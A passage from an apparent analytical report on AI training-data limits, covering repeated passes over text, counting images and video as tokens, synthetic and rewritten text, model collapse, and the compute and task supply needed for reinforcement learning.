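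Their method may be more useful for deciding how much data to buy. In an example where some of the constants are assumed, a developer on a fixed budget makes 2.7 passes over the data when text costs the same as web pages, and 80 passes when it costs 100 times as much. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, the higher price is about $1.40 per million tokens.

### From billions of tokens to hundreds of trillions

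Reaching 500 trillion tokens means extrapolating about 11,000-fold from the dataset in the four-pass comparison, and about 300,000-fold from Kim and colleagues' largest dataset, which had 1.6 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues found similar gains in data efficiency at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 million tokens, and curves fitted to these points predict that the gains will persist. But each curve has three adjustable constants and only four points, and most of the points are themselves extrapolations.

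*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that, for linear regression, repeated data keep their value for more passes when the dataset is larger. If the same is true of language models, four passes is a cautious limit for web data. But linear regression is far simpler than a language model, and the result conflicts with what Bryant and Liu's constants imply.

The value of repeating data also depends on how much compute a run has for its amount of unique data. On 500 trillion tokens, a run of 2e29 FLOP would use 2.7 times the compute of an optimal single pass, and one of 1.6e30 FLOP would use 21 times. Muennighoff and colleagues' four-pass run used about 16 times, so these frontier runs would be vastly larger but have a familiar balance between compute and data. The tuned models that Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens used at least 240 times. A frontier run would reach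 that range only if usable text were scarce and compute kept growing quickly. For example, a run of 1.6e30 FLOP on 100 trillion tokens would use about 530 times. In that case, better regularisation could recover a good part of the value that the older formula counts as lost.

Duplicate pages on the raw web add to the repetition. A model trained for four passes on data containing five copies of a page would see that page 20 times. Muennighoff and colleagues found that 59 passes worked best whether or not they removed more duplicates, but they tested this on 100 million tokens from a dataset that was already fairly clean.

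The largest gap in the evidence is probably model design. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* tested only dense models and names mixtures of experts as the extension most likely to change its conclusions. The many extra parameters in a mixture of experts could let it memorise repeated text sooner, but each expert sees only part of the text, which could have the opposite effect. Developers who plan to make many passes with such a model therefore can't yet rely on these formulas to decide when to stop.

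## Can synthetic data, images, video or reinforcement learning make up the shortfall?

Synthetic data, images, video and reinforcement learning can all use a lot of compute, but nobody has shown that any of them can replace human text in a frontier run. By a rough conversion, the internet's images and video hold almost as much data as its text, so adding them would support a training run about 3.5 times as large as text alone would. In controlled tests, however, visual data hardly changed how well models handled language. Having a language model rewrite web pages has worked in small experiments and might double or triple the useful text. Reinforcement learning needs very little new text, but it needs many problems whose answers software can check.

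### Counting images and video in tokens

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the August 2024 analysis that found 2e29 FLOP feasible, counts about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The video figure comes mostly from YouTube, which had around 14 billion videos averaging just over ten minutes, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total. The image figure comes from an estimate that people take about a trillion photographs a year. Many of those photographs stay on their owners' phones, so developers could probably collect far fewer.

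To compare pictures with text, one has to decide how many tokens a picture is worth. A tokeniser turns an image into a list of codes from a fixed dictionary. A code from a dictionary with 2^k entries carries at most k bits, and a typical text token carries up to 16. One efficient tokeniser describes a small image with 32 codes of 11 bits each, which makes 352 bits, or 22 text tokens. Epoch AI uses 22 tokens for each image and each second of video, so

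(10 trillion + 10 trillion) × 22 = 440 trillion tokens,

or roughly 400 trillion.

Other choices give very different answers. By one estimate, a tiny image holds as much information as two or three words, while Chameleon, a model that handles both text and images, uses 1,024 tokens per image. Epoch AI used a range of 2 to 290 tokens per image, which it called extremely rough. The table adds the visual tokens to 500 trillion tokens of text and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Text alone would support a training run of 7.5e28 FLOP.

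| Tokens per image or second of video | Visual tokens, in trillions | Largest run on text and visual data, in FLOP | Delay to the shortage at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 8.7e28 | 0.1 years |
| 22 | 440 | 2.7e29 | 0.8 years |
| 290 | 5,800 | 1.2e31 | 3.1 years |
| 1,024 | 20,500 | 1.3e32 | 4.6 years |

Epoch AI says its central estimate of the available text, image and video data would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone. But that estimate is 940 trillion tokens, 1.9 times the 500 trillion from text. Because training compute grows with roughly the square of the data, this would allow runs only 3.5 times larger. For a tenfold increase, images and video would each have to supply about as much data as text does.

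The lower rows of the table are also less encouraging than they look. Using 1,024 tokens per photograph instead of 22 takes nearly 50 times as much compute for each photograph but doesn't add any photographs, and the model may learn only a little more from each one.

Audio adds less. Epoch AI estimates there are 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio that doesn't duplicate other sources, worth at most 50 to 100 trillion tokens. Transcribing speech yields even less. At three tokens per second, all 350 billion seconds of indexed podcasts would produce about 1 trillion tokens of text. Transcripts of all the internet's video would come to only 30 trillion tokens, even if someone were talking in every second of it.

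Epoch AI's full estimate for all these sources in 2030 runs from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens (a quadrillion is 1,000 trillion). It illustrates the high end as follows:

- The indexed web has 2 quadrillion tokens of text. There are 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, which adds 4 quadrillion, for a total of 6 quadrillion.
- The stock doubles by 2030, to 12 quadrillion.
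- Filtering removes 80%, leaving 2.4 quadrillion.
- Developers train on the rest ten times, which gives roughly 20 quadrillion.

The corresponding training runs range from 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, a factor of more than 3,000. The low end is smaller than the central estimate for text alone, so images and video could add almost nothing.

### What visual data do for language

For improving a language model, the number of visual tokens matters less than what the model learns from them. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual and mixed data, and compared them with a model trained only on the text. Models trained with plain video predicted web text about as well as the text-only model, or slightly better. Models trained with captioned images did slightly worse, perhaps because captions read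 so differently from ordinary web pages.

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test. Both models in each pair were trained on the same text and image-text examples, but one had every image replaced with blank padding. The models had 71 million to 3 billion active parameters and processed up to 325 billion tokens, including 75 billion from the image-text examples. Removing the images changed the loss on pure text by −0.095% to +0.128%, with an average of −0.006%.

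For comparison, the corrected loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts that 10% more text would lower the largest model's loss by about 0.2%. So the images helped the model predict text much less, per token, than more text would have. The images did help with some written questions about space, such as finding a route or keeping track of where objects are. On 15 general language tests, the two kinds of model scored about the same on average.

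The benefit seems to go mainly from text to images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept visual data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Each addition improved the model's understanding of images. Learning to generate images neither helped nor harmed its other abilities.

Developers still have good reasons to train on images, since a model that operates a web browser has to process images of the screen. Among the models Epoch AI looked at in 2024, images made up between 15% and 37% of the training data, though the figure for GPT-4 was only a rumour. If visual data took a third of the 820 trillion tokens in a 2e29 FLOP run, the text requirement would fall to about 550 trillion, but only because the developer would be using less of its compute on language.

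Vision may also use up its data faster than language does. Tong and colleagues found that the optimal amount of visual data grew with compute as C^0.63 in dense models, compared with C^0.53 for text. Ten times the visual data would then support about 39 times the compute, rather than the 100 times it would support if data and parameters grew equally. In mixtures of experts, the exponents were closer, at 0.64 for vision and 0.59 for text. These experiments went up to about 1e21 FLOP, so they provide little evidence about exactly how much data frontier runs need.

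### How developers make synthetic text

Synthetic text is most reliable where checking is easier than writing. A model can write many programs, test each one, and keep only those that pass. The same method works for mathematics when software can check the answer. Epoch AI suggests that it might also work for essays or research papers, with a second model as the judge, but any mistakes the judge makes would limit the quality of the selected text.

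In rewriting, the developer gives a language model a real document, such as a web page, and asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts come mainly from the page, so the model has to supply fewer itself. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, can help a developer catch up, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distill.

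Several developers have disclosed that they use synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) lists Microsoft's Phi-4, whose developers relied on textbook-style synthetic text and acknowledged that it can increase factual errors, and Meta's Llama 4, which had a separate training stage on synthetic reasoning data. According to Epoch AI, Meta had already used synthetic data in Llama 3.1 for long documents, less common languages and software tool use. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a data company's account of its own product, describes rephrasing on a scale of trillions of tokens. None of these disclosures gives the synthetic share of a frontier training run.

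### What generation costs

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that generating all of a training run's text synthetically might double the compute required. Suppose a developer has a model with N parameters and wants to train a new one with ten times the compute. If parameters and training tokens grow by the same factor, the new model has √10 times as many parameters, so training it on one token takes 6 × √10 × N FLOP, or about 19N.

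The old model's ordinary output would not be good enough. Epoch AI assumes that if the old model reasons step by step, using ten times the usual compute, its output matches that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating each token then takes 10 × 2N = 20N FLOP, almost exactly as much as training the new model on it.

On this argument, a developer with 2e29 FLOP would use 1e29 to write text and 1e29 to train, and would need about 580 trillion synthetic tokens. If only one generated token in ten were usable, generation would take about ten times as much compute as training. DeepMind went further with AlphaGo Zero, using roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the model. But Epoch AI called the argument speculative, because nobody had shown that it works for pretraining a frontier model, and left synthetic data out of its 2030 estimate. A year later, it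 was more confident, expecting synthetic and multimodal data together to make the problem surmountable.

Rewriting is cheaper because the model doesn't have to reason at length. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, calculate the total as

C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D,

where N_r is the size of the rewriting model and R is the share of training tokens that it wrote. The 4 counts one forward pass to read the original and one to write the new version. If the rewriter is as large as the new model and writes 32% of the tokens, rewriting adds 21% to the cost of training. If it writes everything, it adds 67%.

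This leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measured a complete pipeline, including training the rewriter. Making the data took 26.7% of total chip time for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. So the compute needed for rewriting is not a serious obstacle, and the value of rewriting depends on how much a model can learn from the new versions.

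### Experiments with rewritten web text

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text, using up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Models given large amounts of data reached the same loss five to ten times faster when a third of the text was rephrased than when it was all web pages. Training only on rephrased text gave no such speedup, and training only on synthetic textbooks was clearly worse than training on web pages.

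The speed-up was probably larger because the baseline was unfiltered web text. Rewriting a messy page also cleans it, so a developer could get part of the same benefit by filtering. The results also suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text than small ones. Text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse.

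Roberts and colleagues used filtered educational pages, which are harder for rewritten text to improve on. They estimated that when human text is plentiful, the best share of rewritten text in the training data rises from under 10% at 3e18 FLOP to 32% at 1e22. They then trained models at 1e22 FLOP with several shares, and 32% gave the lowest average loss across 16 collections of text, at 0.983 bits per byte compared with 1.061 for human text alone.

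Most of that gain came from a few collections. The loss on programming code fell from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for a third of the total improvement. On one large set of ordinary web pages, the loss barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.828. The rewriter had been trained on mathematics and code that were missing from the new model's human text, and the new model probably learned some of that knowledge from the rewriter's output. This is distillation, which would not help a developer whose best model has already learned from everything available.

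Their second experiment is closer to a frontier developer's position. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text, trained a rewriter on them, and used its rewrites to train a new model of the same size. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model did better than the best model trained on the human text alone, even when that text was repeated. For the 3-billion-parameter model, repeating the human text raised the loss after three passes, while adding rewrites kept lowering it.

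The gain can't come from new facts, since the rewriter was trained on no other data. Perhaps different versions of a page make it harder for the model to memorise the wording and easier to learn the content. If so, the benefit should run out after enough versions, as it does with repeated passes over the same text.

If rewritten text made up 30% of the training data, 500 trillion human tokens would become about 710 trillion, and the largest balanced run would double to 1.5e29 FLOP. If it made up two-thirds, there would be 1,500 trillion tokens, enough for a run of 7e29 FLOP. Kang and colleagues found that mixtures with one-third and two-thirds rephrased text performed about equally well as data increased, which gives some support to the higher share. But both estimates depend on a rewritten token being as useful as a new human one, and the datasets in these experiments were thousands of times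 smaller than those considered here.

### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models trained on their own output get worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before, and found that quality degraded with each generation, which they called model collapse.

Rare things disappear first. A model that generates a finite amount of text will leave out some unusual facts and phrases by chance, and its successor can't learn what isn't there. The effect is easiest to see with numbers instead of text. Suppose that each generation estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from n samples, and the next generation draws its samples from that estimate. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance after T generations is on average

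(1 − 1/n)^T

times the original. With 100 samples and 100 generations, only 37% of the variance remains.

This assumes that every generation throws away the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the human data they already have. Later theory mostly supports them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that models must drift from the original distribution when synthetic data fully replace real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that the share of real data must be high enough to keep the process stable.

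Researchers disagree about whether mixing synthetic and real data is safe. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Kang and colleagues, who give the figure as 1%, note that the theory uses highly simplified models and that its supporting language experiment used a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. In their own much larger experiments, rephrased text did not cause this harm, but mixtures with invented textbooks showed some of the predicted damage. They tested only one generation, so a slow decline over many generations remains possible.

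Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed when it does significantly worse than it would have on the same amount of human data. That is the wrong test for a developer that has run out of human text, because that much human data doesn't exist. The developer needs to know whether adding synthetic text is better than repeating the human text it already has, and the experiment with 5 billion tokens suggests that it can be.

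Accidental use of synthetic text is harder to control because the web now contains many unlabelled AI-written pages. Roberts and colleagues dealt with this by using only pages archived before 2023. A frontier developer can do the same, but would lose everything people have written since.

### Reinforcement learning needs tasks

Reinforcement learning uses compute to have a model attempt a problem many times. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model writes its own training text, but the developer has to supply the problem and a reliable way to check the result. For a mathematics problem, the check can be a known answer. For an agent that works with software, the developer has to build an environment for it to act in and a test of whether it did the job.

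*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The standard setup allowed 16 attempts at each problem, each up to 14,336 tokens long. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, where N is the number of parameters, so one round on one problem took up to 1.5e16 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model. Processing a 200-token problem once in pretraining would take about 1e13 FLOP, or 1,500 times less.

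Developers can also reuse the problems. The longest run lasted 7,400 steps, and at the standard 48 problems per step it would have gone through the whole set about seven times.

But a problem is useful only while the model solves it on some attempts and fails on others. The method compares each attempt with the average score for the same problem, so if all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing. When the chance of success is 1%, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time. Problems that are too hard waste compute, and useful problems become too easy as the model improves, so developers need a continuing supply of harder ones.

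Suppose a frontier run divides 2e29 FLOP equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The pretraining half suits a dense model with about 29 trillion parameters. At 14,336 tokens per attempt and ten rounds per problem, the reinforcement learning half would require about 190 million problems, several thousand times as many as Khatri and colleagues used. Long agent tasks of a million tokens per attempt would reduce that to about 2.7 million, but each one is harder to build and check. Nobody has published a count of suitable tasks comparable to the estimates for web text.

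### How far more reinforcement learning helps

Khatri and colleagues measured how performance rises with compute, using over 400,000 hours of chip time. They described it with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model gets 91% of the possible gain with ten times C_mid, and the next tenfold increase in compute adds only another 8 percentage points.

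They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run, and it predicted the second half closely. With their best method, the ceiling was 61% of problems solved. Some changes raised the ceiling itself, including using a bigger model and using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, which moved it from 52% to 61%. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters matched the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

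The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so it shows that more compute on the same tasks eventually stops helping. It can't predict how much new tasks would raise the ceiling, which matters most for forecasting. The experiments were also small by frontier standards. A run of 100,000 chip-hours on the hardware used comes to less than 4e23 FLOP at 40% utilisation, under a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

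Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

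Chip time can overstate the FLOP used, because chips sit idle while slow attempts finish. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, gives utilisation of 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning, compared with 85% for continued pretraining. The 85% figure is so high that it probably measures the share of time the chips were busy rather than the share of their peak speed they reached. The developer also kept 32 extra chips running throughout each stage just to grade answers.

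The best share of compute for reinforcement learning probably rises with the total budget. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a test with mathematical text showed the same pattern. A shortage of pretraining data would therefore make reinforcement learning less effective too.

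### New abilities or old ones made reliable

How much compute reinforcement learning can usefully use depends on whether it creates new abilities in a model or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it creates new abilities, developers could keep adding tasks and compute long after the text had run out. Otherwise, pretraining limits what the model can do, and a shortage of text remains a problem.

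Shen and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, given many attempts at each problem, models solved at least as many problems before reinforcement learning as after it. This suggests that the training only made them use existing abilities more often. But Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pretraining into new ones.

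AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned without human data and became stronger than its predecessors by playing only against itself. But a board game has few legal moves and an exact result. A language model that began by producing random text would almost never produce a correct answer to learn from, so developers start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model.

On easy puzzles in the chess experiments, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. For a user, an answer that used to appear once in a thousand attempts and now appears every time is effectively a new ability. Whether the ability is new or was only rare before matters more to a developer deciding how to use its compute. Reinforcement learning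 reliably raised the share of puzzles that the models solved on the first attempt. When the models had 16 attempts, it helped the larger ones very little, and more pretraining was often a better use of the same compute.
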